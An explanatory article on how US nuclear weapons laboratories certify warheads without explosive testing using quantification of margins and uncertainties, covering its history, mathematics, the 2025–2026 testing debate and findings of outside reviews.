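# Quantification of margins and uncertainties: certifying nuclear weapons without testing

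## Why the United States certifies nuclear weapons without exploding them

The three US nuclear weapons laboratories have used a framework called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) since about 2001 to judge whether warheads will work. For each critical step in a weapon's operation, they estimate the margin between expected performance and failure, and check that it exceeds the uncertainty in their estimates.

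The three US nuclear weapons laboratories need a way to certify warheads without testing because the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, yet the government must still decide every year whether its aging warheads are safe and reliable. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear parts of the weapons, and Sandia is responsible for the parts that arm and fire them. All three work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department of Energy.

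### The parts of a warhead

*Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, describes the parts of a modern warhead. The nuclear explosive package has two stages. The primary explodes first, and its energy drives the secondary, which releases the additional energy that makes the weapon militarily significant. Yield is the total energy released. The remaining parts, the nonnuclear components, control the warhead's use, arming and firing.

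Engineers can test nonnuclear components like any other hardware, trying enough of them to do statistics on the results. They can't do this with the explosive package. Each stage of its operation depends closely on the output of the previous stage, and the response is nonlinear, so a small shortfall early on can become a large one later. The whole sequence happens very quickly, at extreme temperatures and pressures. Laboratories can shock a sample of material with explosives, or use large lasers to approach the conditions inside a weapon, but some of the processes in the package occur only in a nuclear explosion.

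As a result, nobody has ever measured how reliable the explosive package is. *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship* (Raboin, 2013), an introduction for newcomers at Livermore, explains that the electrical systems have enough test data to support a reliability figure with a stated level of confidence. The explosive package never did, even in the years of nuclear testing. In reports to the Department of Defense, its reliability is simply asserted to be 1.0. Because no one can run the package often enough to count its failures, QMU instead estimates how far it is from failing.

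### What the tests did, and what they left behind

Before 1992, the United States certified new designs for the stockpile partly through successful test explosions in Nevada. Designers also used the tests to calibrate their computer codes. According to *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (Goodwin and Juzaitis, 2006), many of the physical models in those codes were incomplete or inaccurate, and the computers of the day limited what anyone could calculate. Designers therefore inserted ad hoc multipliers until the calculations matched the test data. These codes worked best for limited interpolation between weapons already tested. They were much less reliable for a weapon that had aged or changed in ways no test had covered.

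The tests also trained designers. Those who had watched their own devices fail learned which parameters mattered and how much extra performance to build in. According to Raboin, they could specify an acceptable design but could rarely quantify the "failure cliffs", the points at which performance drops sharply. Their experience let them certify weapons on their own judgment, but someone would have to write down the margins once they retired.

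The obvious substitute for new tests is the archive of old ones. The Department of Energy's official list has 1,054 tests, 24 of them joint with Britain. Some tests set off more than one device, which brings the number of detonations to 1,149. GAO put the total number of tests at about 1,000. *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005), a review by the JASON panel of scientists who advise the government, gives "nearly 1200" tests of all kinds in one passage and about 1,000 underground tests in another. The higher figure is probably a rounded count of detonations. The review also says testing ended in 1991, but the last test took place on September 23, 1992, the date given in *An Overview of QMU at Sandia* (Miller, 2015), a set of training slides.

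The archive of past tests is large, but most tests recorded broad results, above all yield. GAO found that only a few had aimed to collect data on the uncertainties in a particular part of the package. Eardley and colleagues added that there is often little data on any one function in any one weapon type. They concluded that the data would not support confident statistics even if underground tests resumed. A few new explosions might settle a specific question about a specific warhead, but they could not establish a failure rate.

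### From stewardship to QMU

Other parts of the nuclear weapons program stopped along with testing. Miller's timeline begins in June 1989 with an FBI raid on the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which led to the shutdown of nuclear operations there. In 1991 and 1992 the government cancelled several weapon programs, and for the first time no new warhead was in development. The existing weapons would have to last well past their design lives, which were generally about 20 years.

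In 1993 Congress and the President directed the Department of Energy to preserve the country's competence in nuclear weapons without testing. The department's Stockpile Stewardship Program does this through simulation, laboratory experiments and inspection of stored weapons. Eardley and colleagues recalled that some people thought testing would have to resume, while others thought the science was unnecessary because the country could keep rebuilding each weapon exactly as it was first built. The second view lost support because manufacturers had essentially made each weapon by hand, some of the original production lines no longer existed, and environmental rules by then restricted some of the old processes.

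The United States adopted stewardship by science, but for some years the purpose of the science was unclear. Critics saw the laboratories' research as what Eardley and colleagues called "a giant sandbox", good work without a clear connection to any problem in the stockpile. In 1997, an advisory committee at Livermore judged the individual projects outstanding but the overall strategy incoherent. It suggested a regularly updated set of documents that would quantify what each project contributed to actual stockpile problems.

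The Department of Energy first tried reorganizing the research, creating 18 programs called campaigns in 1999. Six covered the science behind assessment, including one each for the primary and the secondary, and cost more than $7 billion from fiscal 2001 to 2005. Nearly half of that went to supercomputing and simulation. The campaigns organized the research better, but senior NNSA officials told GAO that they still lacked a coherent way to relate it to the needs of the stockpile. In 2002 an NNSA advisory committee called the certification process ill defined and unevenly applied.

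By then Livermore had already tried something like QMU. Raboin traced its first use to about 2000, when the laboratory was certifying a life extension of the W87, a missile warhead that entered the stockpile in 1986. Life extension means replacing or refurbishing parts, so the laboratory had to show that the altered warhead would still work. Comparing margins with uncertainties gave it a quantitative basis for judging each change. This work demanded more rigor and more knowledge of the weapon than earlier certifications had. Accounts of QMU's origin differ slightly because GAO's date of 2001 marks the start of joint work by Livermore and Los Alamos on a common framework, a year or so after the first application.

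The two laboratories held workshops in June and December 2001 and continued them in 2002. In January 2002 they presented the method to an advisory group of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of nuclear forces. Bruce Goodwin of Livermore and Raymond Juzaitis of Los Alamos, both associate directors for weapons work, then set it out in a short paper. Miller dates their letter to March 28, 2003, and the laboratories made the text public in 2006.

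Goodwin and Juzaitis proposed that experts draw up a watch list of the factors most critical to a weapon's performance, and that the margin divided by the uncertainty be well above 1 for every item. Much of the appeal was managerial, because a ratio close to 1 shows where research money would be useful, and a comfortable ratio is a reason to stop spending. They reported that this reasoning had already guided the decision on one major experiment, which the laboratories judged by how much they expected it to reduce an important uncertainty. Judging experiments this way was an answer to the sandbox complaint.

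They acknowledged that a watch list can contain only the problems somebody has thought of, and that, judging by history, a major surprise in the stockpile could be expected every few years. Their remedies were peer review, outside panels, and "red teams" with the authority to question everything the designers had done.

### Who signs the annual assessment

The President established a yearly assessment of the stockpile in 1995. Federal law, in Chapter 602 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, now sets out the duties and the schedule.

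| Deadline | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| December 1 | The heads of the three laboratories and the commander of Strategic Command | Each reports on the weapon types for which he or she is responsible |
| February 1 | The Secretaries of Defense and Energy | They send every report to the President, unchanged, with their own conclusions |
| March 15 | The President | The President forwards the material to Congress |

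If the President misses the March date, the laboratory heads and the commander must brief the congressional defense committees themselves by March 30.

According to the National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, the work starts with a detailed review of each weapon, signed by senior officials from the responsible design laboratory and from Sandia. Each laboratory head must also use a red team that includes experts from the other two laboratories. Strategic Command has its own advisers, including retired weapon designers, production managers and senior officers, who examine the laboratories' analysis separately and report to the commander.

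Officials must state in each December report whether a nuclear test is necessary. An official who thinks one is must name the specific test and explain why nothing else would resolve the problem. Officials must also list tests that would be useful but not necessary. Under the law, a test is thus a way to resolve an identified problem, which is consistent with what the archive can and cannot support.

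By 2006 NNSA had endorsed QMU as the principal method for assessing and certifying the stockpile. The National Academies' committee that examined the 2007 assessment found that QMU was increasingly used, but warned against treating it as the sole justification for the conclusions. Raboin wrote in 2013 that Los Alamos and Livermore reported QMU results for the explosive package every year, and Miller's 2015 slides extend the framework to the entire weapon throughout its life. However, Congress has not written QMU into the section of law on annual assessments, which requires the laboratory heads to provide only a concise statement on whether their "science-based tools and methods" are adequate. The assessments go to the President and Congress only in classified form, so how much the current ones rely on QMU is not public.

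### The moratorium in 2026

The moratorium still holds, but its legal basis is weaker than many people assume. Chapter 602 bars underground tests after September 1996, but lifts the ban if another country tests after that date. India and Pakistan both tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. On a plain reading, the domestic ban lapsed long ago, leaving only presidential policy and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which the United States has signed but not ratified. The treaty is not in force, but its signatories are still bound to respect its purpose, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by groups that support the ban.

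President Trump put the policy in doubt on October 29, 2025, when he directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was not clear what he meant, and later remarks by the Vice President and the Secretary of Defense did not clarify it. Some listeners thought he was talking about missiles. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that testing warheads is the Department of Energy's job, and that the department already tests them constantly by non-explosive means.

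Five months later, in March 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told senators that the administration was still assessing how to carry out the order, and he did not rule out full-scale underground explosions. The same week, Admiral Richard Correll of Strategic Command endorsed the latest assessment by the Energy Department and the Pentagon, which had found that the arsenal was safe and reliable and that no test was needed (Navy Times, *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*, 2026). That assessment drew on classified reports by the laboratory directors.

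NNSA's political leadership has separated the technical question of whether explosive tests are needed from the decision to conduct them. Brandon Williams, now the agency's administrator, said at his confirmation hearing in April 2025 that he would not recommend testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*. In May 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright said there was no need for explosive tests, as Salem (2026) reported in *Wright*. Williams agreed on the technical side but told the same audience that testing also had "a geopolitical and a political component" and that the choice belonged to the President, according to the Russian state agency TASS.

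The argument for resuming tests is therefore mostly about what other countries are doing, rather than whether the warheads work. The administration alleges that Russia secretly conducted tests with a nuclear yield in 2019 and that China did so in 2020. Both countries deny it, and some experts dispute the allegations. A minority of specialists argue on technical grounds that only explosions can verify aging warheads. Losey (2025) reported in *Experts* a strategic objection to resuming, that if the United States tested, other countries would follow and would have more to learn from testing.

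NNSA's budget request for fiscal 2027 has no line item for nuclear testing (Exchange Monitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2026), but it would raise spending on production modernization by 65 percent, to $8.8 billion. The underground blast that NNSA (2026) announced in Nevada on September 30 used chemical explosives and was intended to improve the detection of other countries' low-yield tests.

The same budget supports seven warhead modernization programs at once, according to the Department of Energy. Under Chapter 602, the stockpile management program may change a weapon only if the laboratories can certify the change without resuming underground testing. Each modernization program therefore adds to the judgments that the laboratories must make from margins, simulations and old test records.

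## How a margin is compared with its uncertainty

QMU starts with a list of things that could go wrong. At Livermore, as Goodwin and Juzaitis described it, a group of experts identifies the critical stages of a weapon's operation, chooses a measure of success for each, and names the credible ways each could fail. The experts then work down a tree of the weapon's functions until they reach observable or calculable quantities, which make up the watch list. Corrosion, extreme temperatures, a redesigned part or a change in manufacturing can put an item on the list.

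Los Alamos lays out the weapon's operation as a timeline, marks the critical points, and assigns a performance gate to each variable that matters at each point. A gate is the range of values for which an expert can give convincing evidence that the weapon will work. All of the normal variation in a healthy weapon should fall well inside the gate. Where only one limit matters, the gate is a threshold that performance must exceed.

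Raboin estimated that a typical warhead has about 100 functional requirements, which can depend on more than 500 parameters. Because there are so many, analysts set aside the few functions whose failure is inconceivable or would not matter, and treat some variations as part of the uncertainty in a higher-level function. For the rest, they estimate a margin under the worst conditions the weapon might meet, which are commonly "old and cold".

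### Why analysts look for cliffs

Eardley and colleagues explained thresholds with a gasoline engine, in which a spark ignites fuel to release energy. If the spark is too weak, the fuel does not burn, but once the spark is strong enough, the energy released hardly depends on the spark's strength. A graph of energy released against spark energy therefore has a cliff. The threshold is the spark energy at which the energy released just reaches the minimum acceptable value.

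Engineers usually estimate the error in an output, R, by multiplying the error in each input, xᵢ, by the slope of the output with respect to that input. If the errors are independent, they combine the results like this:

δR = √[ Σ (∂R/∂xᵢ × δxᵢ)² ]

The formula keeps only the first term of a Taylor series, so it works when the output changes smoothly over the whole range of the errors. Suppose the designed spark is 10 units and the threshold is 6. The curve is almost flat at 10, so the formula gives almost no uncertainty in the output, however large the error in the spark. But an error of 5 units could leave the spark below the threshold, with no output at all. Closer to the threshold, the curve is very steep, and its slope may even be infinite. Ignition there can also depend on the temperature or the fuel mixture, and may be partly random.

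For this reason, QMU analysts measure the distance to the cliff instead of the spread in the output. Gates also let them treat each step separately. Once the fuel ignites, almost nothing about the spark affects what happens next, so they only need to know whether the spark passed the gate.

### Margin, uncertainty and their ratio

The formulas for a threshold appear in the National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*:

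M = V − T

U = U₁ + U₂

V is the best estimate of performance at the low end of the normal operating range, and T is the best estimate of the threshold. U₁ is how far the true performance might fall below V, and U₂ is how far the true threshold might lie above T. The difference M − U is the "white space" between the lowest credible performance and the highest credible threshold, and it is positive whenever M/U is greater than 1.

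Raboin instead combined the two errors by root sum of squares, U = √(U₁² + U₂²). This gives a smaller U because it assumes the errors are independent and so unlikely to be at their worst together. Analysts must also decide how large an error to count, which they usually state in standard deviations, or sigmas.

Consider a gate where the expected performance is 10, the threshold is 6, and each has a one-sigma error of 1. The margin is 4. The ratio depends on the two choices:

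| Size of error counted | Errors added | Root sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| One sigma (1 unit each) | U = 2, M/U = 2 | U = 1.41, M/U = 2.83 |
| Two sigma (2 units each) | U = 4, M/U = 1 | U = 2.83, M/U = 1.41 |

All four cases use the same evidence. For one-sigma errors combined by root sum of squares, Raboin regarded a ratio above 3 as high confidence and one below 2 as a reason for more study. By that convention the gate falls just short of high confidence, but adding two-sigma errors leaves it with no white space. A ratio therefore means little without its convention, and the laboratories have used different ones. Goodwin and Juzaitis required the margin to exceed the uncertainty "significantly", but GAO pointed out that they never defined the word.

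### How the laboratories estimate uncertainty

Margins are easier to estimate than uncertainties. Raboin advised newcomers to estimate the margin first, then set a conservative limit on the uncertainty, and refine both if the ratio of margin to uncertainty was below 2.

The three laboratories carry out the second step differently, according to the National Academies' *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU*. Los Alamos has concentrated on varying the inputs to a simulation of a particular weapon and recording how much the calculated yield of the primary changes. This shows the effect of uncertainty in the inputs, but it doesn't reveal errors in the simulation's equations, which would affect every run. Livermore has tried to develop one comprehensive model that explains the test results of many different primaries. Because the same model has to fit all of them, the differences between its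 results and the test data give some idea of the error in the model as well as in its inputs.

Sandia can estimate the variation in many of its components directly from tests. But it can't test statistically significant numbers of some components, and it can't expose any component to a nearby nuclear explosion, though some must be able to survive one. In those cases Sandia depends on simulation too.

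### What a ratio means as a probability

Turning a ratio into a probability of failure requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed. Eardley and colleagues calculated that an M/U of 2 gives more than 99.8 percent assurance if the errors are Gaussian (follow a bell curve). They subtracted U from the margin before dividing, so their ratio of 2 puts the threshold three sigma below the expected performance and equals a ratio of 3 under the National Academies' definition of the margin. The probability of failure at three sigma is about 0.13 percent.

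They warned that a distribution with long tails would need a much larger ratio. One example is the Lorentzian, which also has a central peak but makes extreme values far more common. If the errors are Lorentzian and U is the half-width of the peak, the same ratio of 2 leaves about a 10 percent chance of failure. Getting back to 0.13 percent would require a threshold about 236 half-widths away. The laboratories have too few data on the explosive package to determine the true shape of the distribution, so they estimate it from simulation and expert judgment.

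McDiarmid's inequality, a theorem in probability, gives a limit that holds for any shape:

probability of failure ≤ exp(−2(M/U)²)

Here M is the distance from the mean performance to a known threshold, and U is much larger than one sigma. To find U, an analyst calculates the largest change in performance that varying each input over its full range could cause, for any fixed values of the other inputs, and takes the root sum of squares of these changes. The probability of failure is at most 13.5 percent when M/U is 1, and at most 0.034 percent when M/U is 2. These limits assume that the inputs vary independently and that the analyst knows their full ranges.

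In *Hypothesis Testing for Validation and Certification*, Scovel and Steinwart (2018) used the inequality to define "confidence" in M/U exactly, as a limit on the chance of approving a system that doesn't perform well enough. When a simulation stands in for the real system, their method also requires knowing the most that each input can change the difference between the two. If engineers can't test the system under its conditions of use, the method requires a known limit on how much the system's behavior differs from that of one they can test. For a nuclear explosive, that limit would depend on expert judgment.

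The inequality can also require a larger margin than a simpler rule would. Wallstrom (2013), in *On the application of McDiarmid's inequality to complex systems*, compared it with the rule that the margin must exceed the largest possible error. For a system with one input and a mean performance midway between its extremes, failure is impossible at a margin-to-uncertainty ratio of 0.5, but the upper bound on failure probability from McDiarmid's inequality is still 61 percent. For a failure probability of 0.5 percent, the inequality requires a smaller margin than the simple rule only if the system has the equivalent of more than 10.6 equally important inputs. The computational models Wallstrom had considered often had three or four.

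Wallstrom argued that the simple rule is essentially QMU as Goodwin and Juzaitis first formulated it. If U is the largest possible error, a ratio above 1 means the system cannot fail. But the largest possible error is often bigger than any margin engineers can build in, so in practice they choose a smaller U, and some possible errors exceed it.

An earlier paper, Wallstrom's *Quantification of margins and uncertainties* (2011), offered a way to include the tails by reformulating QMU as a graphical model, a network of linked probabilities. Each performance measure has a probability distribution and a gate, and the weapon works if every value falls inside its gate. The model's output is a reliability between 0 and 1. QMU confidence corresponds to a reliability of exactly 1 when the errors have strict limits, but Wallstrom found that it is not always a good proxy for reliability when the errors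 have long tails.

In a conference talk on the framework, Wallstrom (2011) gave an example of each kind of mistake. In the first, four gates with Gaussian errors can all meet the QMU standard while the system's reliability is only 0.83. This figure fits a U of two sigma, which gives each gate about a 95 percent chance of success. In the second, one performance measure has four independent Gaussian errors, and the system fails the QMU standard despite a reliability of 0.9999. Adding four two-sigma errors gives a U of eight sigma, but the combined error has a standard deviation of only two sigma, so a margin just under eight sigma fails the standard even though it is very safe.

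One objection is that someone must supply the distributions, which QMU seems to avoid. Wallstrom replied that every method makes some assumption about the tails, and that cutting them off at U amounts to giving them zero probability, the least cautious assumption possible. The remedy suggested in the talk was to try many distributions. This reflects the uncertainty in the tails better, but it produces a range of reliabilities, and the test archive contains too little data to narrow that range much.

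### Acting on the result

If a ratio is too low, the laboratory can raise the margin or reduce the uncertainty. Otherwise it can accept the result. Most of the failure modes that Eardley and colleagues heard about had ratios between 2 and 10. One component of one weapon had an unsatisfactory ratio, so the laboratories changed the design to raise it. The change slightly lowered the ratio for another part of the weapon.

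Los Alamos has made similar changes. According to the National Academies, its analysis of the primary of the W88, a submarine missile warhead, led to two design changes that the laboratory expected to add margin. QMU also allowed the laboratory to close a nine-year investigation of a possible defect. In Raboin's experience, however, the ratios of older weapons improved mostly because scientists understood the uncertainties better, and larger margins came mainly from refurbishment.

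Eardley and colleagues warned that changing a design to increase a margin may also increase the uncertainty, because no one can check the altered design with a nuclear test. The National Academies added that the change could activate a different failure mechanism. For instance, a design with more yield margin might be less safe in an accident. Raising the ratio at one gate is therefore a reason to recheck the others.

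### Why there is no single probability for the whole weapon

A warhead has to pass every gate, but converting each ratio into a probability and multiplying them is valid only if the errors are independent. Suppose there are ten gates, each with a Gaussian error and a threshold three sigma away. If the errors are independent, the chance of passing all ten is about 98.7 percent. If one shared error affects all ten gates equally, they pass or fail together and the chance is about 99.9 percent, even though the individual ratios are the same.

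The gates may also affect one another, since barely passing one may make the next harder to pass. The National Academies' *Overview* states that a valid method must include such connections. Eardley and colleagues thought treating the gates as independent was a sensible first approach, but that some cases might require carrying the actual values from one gate to the next. They acknowledged that doing so "negates the idea of a gate".

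The two design laboratories do not calculate an overall probability, mainly because they lack the data. In 2004, an NNSA advisory panel called the Science Council reported that it had seen no evidence of a method, even in principle, for deriving such a probability from the separate margins and uncertainties. People at the laboratories objected that the council had mistaken QMU for a form of statistical analysis, which the test archive could not support. According to Raboin, the weapons program had stopped giving the Department of Defense statistical confidence levels in the mid-1960s, before QMU, because they reflected only sampling error and might have seemed to cover errors of judgment as well.

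A single probability can also obscure the kind of uncertainty involved. The National Academies compared two imaginary stockpiles. In the first, the uncertainty is aleatory: manufacturing variation causes 10 percent of the devices to fail, and using two devices raises the chance of at least one success from 90 to 99 percent. In the second, the uncertainty is epistemic: the devices are practically identical, but scientists are unsure of a property of the material, so there is a 90 percent chance that all of them work and a 10 percent chance that none do. Using a second device doesn't improve those odds. Both stockpiles could be called "90 percent reliable", but a commander would want to know which one they had.

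### Failure modes that nobody has listed

Ensuring that the watch list is complete is the weakest step in the procedure. Analysts can make U larger to allow for a poor estimate, but they cannot allow for a failure mode missing from the list. Raboin called such an omission the most serious kind of unknown, because the analysis may then be addressing the wrong problem. Early assessments left large gaps in coverage. In the 2007 assessment, the laboratories explicitly applied QMU to only one performance measure for each warhead, the one they assumed was most important.

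The red team is the strongest of the safeguards that Goodwin and Juzaitis proposed, because it can start its own studies, whereas peer reviewers examine work that others have done. In one refurbishment, the laboratories also had separate teams draw up the watch list and do the refurbishing. But few people have the necessary expertise, and most of them belong to the same community and learned from the same tests, so they may well overlook the same things. The National Academies favored reviews by the rival laboratory partly because it would use different codes and methods.

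Eardley and colleagues thought that worry about unknown failures should not stall the work. They argued that the objection applies to any approach short of resuming nuclear tests, and that designers already had a qualitative understanding of nearly everything in weapon design. They were more concerned that this knowledge would disappear as the designers retired. Their argument is a good reason to keep using QMU, since refusing to calculate the known margins would not reveal the unknown failures. It offers less reassurance, because the designers' knowledge came from weapons that were new when tested, and the stockpile now consists of old and altered ones. Eardley and colleagues also accepted that QMU could miss a failure mode entirely.

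They also suggested measuring how often the experts had been wrong. From informal conversations with laboratory staff, they estimated that about 24 of nearly 1,200 US tests had surprised the people who planned them. In some, the yield was unexpected, and in others a device that should have produced no nuclear yield produced one. The error rate is therefore about 2 percent, or 2.3 percent using the official total of 1,054 tests.

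The estimate is rough, and the true rate for stockpile weapons could be lower, because designers had tested and analyzed them more thoroughly than earlier devices and because some of the tests deliberately explored what designers were unsure about. But the test record gives little evidence of how well experts can predict the effects of decades of aging. If 2 percent is even approximately right, expert error is about 15 times as likely as failure at a Gaussian gate with a three-sigma margin, which has a probability of 0.13 percent. Eardley and colleagues proposed that a historian from outside the weapons program go through the test records, count the surprises properly and publish the result.

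## What the National Academies and other reviewers found

Outside reviewers began examining QMU within a year of the Goodwin and Juzaitis paper. They all approved of the idea but found that the laboratories had not finished developing it.

### The first three reviews

NNSA's Science Council completed the earliest review, a quick and informal "Friendly Review," in March 2004. The council saw no method, even in principle, for deriving an overall probability of success. It called QMU a major step in the right direction, but according to Eardley and colleagues it also reported that most designers neither understood the method well nor followed it, and that some were hostile to it. The council believed QMU rested on the assumption that simulations can accurately predict how a nuclear explosion develops. An NNSA official told GAO that he had passed the council's recommendations to the laboratory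 directors to implement as they saw fit.

In 2005, the JASON panel found QMU "highly promising" but unfinished. It saw encouraging ratios of 2 to 10 for most failure modes, but people at the laboratories disagreed about what QMU was. Managers regarded it as a way to set priorities. Some scientists thought statistics was central to it, and others did not. Senior designers worried that their younger colleagues would rely on simulations instead of test data, while some younger designers expected an endless search for precise answers to badly posed questions. The panel recommended treating QMU as a management tool and asked the two design laboratories to write an authoritative definition.

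The reviewers also raised the possibility that a weapon's performance might be partly chaotic, so that differences too small to control could change the outcome however well the program was managed. Nobody knows how large this effect is, because the United States never ran a series of identical tests.

GAO's 2006 audit found that the laboratories applied QMU differently. Livermore calculated a ratio of margin to uncertainty for a key failure mode of the W80, a cruise missile warhead. Los Alamos preferred not to calculate a single ratio for a gate, partly because the Department of Defense might think the method more formal than it was. Officials at both laboratories said that Sandia did not "do" QMU because it could test its components. Sandia officials replied that they had used their own version for a long time and that the other two laboratories had left them out.

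GAO was more critical of NNSA's management. NNSA had told Congress that QMU would be complete in 2010 and that it was 10 percent complete at the end of fiscal 2004. An official responsible for the work told GAO that the percentages were not very meaningful and that he had no specific criteria for measuring them. Another NNSA plan indicated completion in 2014. GAO recommended an agreed technical description of QMU, regular collaboration among the laboratories, an integrated plan, annual technical reviews and measurable targets.

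In its reply, which GAO printed with the audit, NNSA agreed that it should coordinate the work better but insisted that QMU was already working. It said that the laboratories had a "common enough" agreement, and that scientists trust a result more when different methods produce it. It also objected to treating certain milestones as proof that QMU was finished. The point about different methods was a good one, and the National Academies later accepted it. NNSA's claim that QMU was already working was less convincing. It wrote that it had applied QMU to the assessment of every weapon system in 2005, but two years later the assessment still covered only one performance measure per warhead.

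### The National Research Council's committee

Congress asked for a fuller review in 2006. Congress and NNSA wanted to know how the laboratories were using QMU, how it contributed to the annual assessment, whether the differences among the laboratories were a problem, and whether QMU could help certify a proposed new warhead. The National Research Council, then the operating arm of the National Academies, published *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology* in 2009. The 2009 report includes the chapters *Use of the QMU Methodology* and *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, and has a classified annex.

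John Ahearne of the scientific research society Sigma Xi chaired the 17-member committee. Its members included Ernest Moniz, later Secretary of Energy, and B. John Garrick, who wrote an appendix on risk assessment. Five members had worked on the JASON study, including its leader, Douglas Eardley, so the agreement between the two reviews is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

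The committee called QMU "a sound and valuable framework" and urged the laboratories to use it more, but concluded that QMU alone cannot certify a warhead. QMU organizes evidence from other sources, such as inspections of stored weapons, aging experiments, tests to failure and investigations of defects, and experienced designers still have to interpret that evidence. The National Academies thought the ratio was most effective for following one weapon over time, for instance to decide when an aging part needs replacing, though even this requires care because the method may change faster than the warhead.

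### How much the laboratories were using QMU

The committee found that the laboratories were making only limited use of QMU. The only measure in the 2007 assessment was whether the primary would produce enough energy to drive the secondary. The laboratories had not yet applied QMU to safety, security or human factors. A Sandia representative described the laboratory as "one percent QMU-ized" as of summer 2007, and one of its senior managers said that quantifying uncertainty was still a goal.

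The best evidence of a practical benefit came from Los Alamos, which credited QMU with the two design changes to the W88 and the end of the nine-year investigation. The W88 was a demanding case because its designers had sought a high yield for its weight, which left the primary with a small margin even under the best conditions. However, this is the laboratory's own account, and older methods might have led to the same changes. QMU had a clearer effect on the 2007 assessment, for which the laboratories used it to calculate uncertainties that, according to the National Academies, they had previously set mainly by expert judgment.

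### What the simulations cannot show

The committee's most serious technical objections concerned the simulation codes, which supply most of the margins and uncertainties for the explosive package. The codes leave out some physical phenomena and model others only crudely. Their input data are imprecise, and there are few experiments to check them against. Even the largest supercomputers of the time could not run the best physics models at a resolution fine enough for the results to converge.

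Where the laboratories lack a detailed understanding of the physics, their simulations use adjustable parameters called knobs. They set four of these knobs to make the simulations match important features of past nuclear tests. The National Academies said the four knobs together represent the largest gap in scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion. A code with fitted knobs will reproduce the tests used to fit it, so its agreement with those tests is weak evidence that it can predict the behavior of a weapon that has since aged or changed.

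Numerical errors add to the problem, because a computer divides space and time into small steps, and steps that are too coarse distort the answer. The laboratories did not estimate this distortion separately, so they could mistake it for an error in the physics. Suppose a test measured 100 units, and a simulation also gives 100, but only because the physics model is 8 units too low and the coarse steps add 8. Finer steps that add only 2 units would lower the result to 94. The more accurate calculation would match the test less closely, and someone might adjust a parameter to correct it. In a different weapon, the two errors might have the same sign and add up to 16 units. The committee warned that confusing the two kinds of error could lead to wrong conclusions about important physics and waste a lot of effort.

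Varying the inputs does not solve this. The committee pointed out that the practice often relies on an unstated assumption that an imperfect code is still good at calculating how sensitive the output is to each input. The results also depend on which inputs the analysts vary and how far. In the studies presented to the committee, analysts had treated every value in the chosen range as equally likely, so it was unclear what the resulting distributions meant. Varying more inputs would almost certainly have widened them.

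The laboratories also had no agreed way to combine these uncertainties. They usually simulated the primary and the secondary separately, and variations in the first calculation did not carry over to the second unless a designer added them. One alternative is to simulate the whole weapon many times with different combinations of inputs and look at the spread in the final yield. This avoids needing a rule to combine the results of the two stages, but it requires far more computing and does not remove errors that affect every run.

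Only comparison with experiments can show how wrong a model is. But even a good record of comparisons does not show how accurate the next simulation will be, because someone must judge whether the new case is similar enough to the old ones. Many fields face a similar difficulty. The National Research Council noted in *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) that computational results almost always depend on uncertain inputs and on approximations that introduce errors.

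Experiments at Livermore's National Ignition Facility soon showed how far simulations can miss when they go beyond what anyone has tested. The laboratories used the facility's lasers to try to ignite fusion in a small fuel capsule, and by 2012 they had failed. The National Research Council's *The Quality of Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) found that the experiments met or exceeded many of their design parameters, but that the models' predictions had been too optimistic. The facility achieved ignition in December 2022, after ten more years of experiments. A fuel capsule differs from a warhead, and the warhead codes are backed by a large archive of tests.

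### A failure rate or a chance that everything fails

The committee used its two imaginary stockpiles, described earlier, to explain why the laboratories should report aleatory and epistemic uncertainty separately. A second device raises the chance of at least one success from 90 to 99 percent only if failures are independent, because the chance that both fail is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent.

Real weapons can have both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that 95 percent of the devices work, and a 20 percent chance that only 70 percent do. A single device again has a 90 percent chance of working, but adding devices improves the odds less than it would if all the variation came from manufacturing.

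| Chance that at least one device works | One device | Two devices | Three devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing variation only | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Shared uncertainty only | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Both, as in the example | 90% | 98% | 99.5% |

The remedies also differ, since tighter manufacturing reduces variation between devices, while experiments reduce uncertainty about materials and physics. The National Academies recommended that the laboratories consider a risk-assessment format called "probability of frequency", which gives the probability of each possible success rate. For the mixed example, it would show an 80 percent probability of a 95 percent success rate and a 20 percent probability of a 70 percent success rate. A commander could then see the one-in-five chance of a serious problem across the whole stockpile.

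This format still requires probabilities that the laboratories may be unable to justify. The committee acknowledged that aleatory and epistemic uncertainty are often hard to separate, and that analysts can sometimes only bound the epistemic part. It said the distinction matters most when the margin and the uncertainty are close in size. When the margin is much larger than the uncertainty, analysts may not need to identify the source of each part of the uncertainty.

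### Different definitions and different methods

The laboratories' results were also hard to compare because they used the same words differently. The National Academies listed the definitions behind the 2007 assessment:

| Item | Sandia | Los Alamos | Livermore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total yield required when setting the minimum for the primary | Not applicable | More than 80% | More than 90% |
| Size of U | One sigma | Two sigma | One sigma |
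| Source of U | Statistical observation | Calculation, expert judgment or both | Calculation, expert judgment or both |
| Reported result | K-factor (M/U at one sigma) | M/U | M/U |

The two differences between the design laboratories affect the ratio in opposite directions. Suppose a primary has an expected output of 10 units and a combined one-sigma uncertainty of 1. If it must produce 6 units to meet the 80 percent standard, the Los Alamos definitions give a margin of 4, an uncertainty of 2 and a ratio of 2. If it must produce 6.5 units to meet the 90 percent standard, the Livermore definitions give a margin of 3.5, an uncertainty of 1 and a ratio of 3.5. Livermore's ratio is higher even though its standard for yield is stricter.

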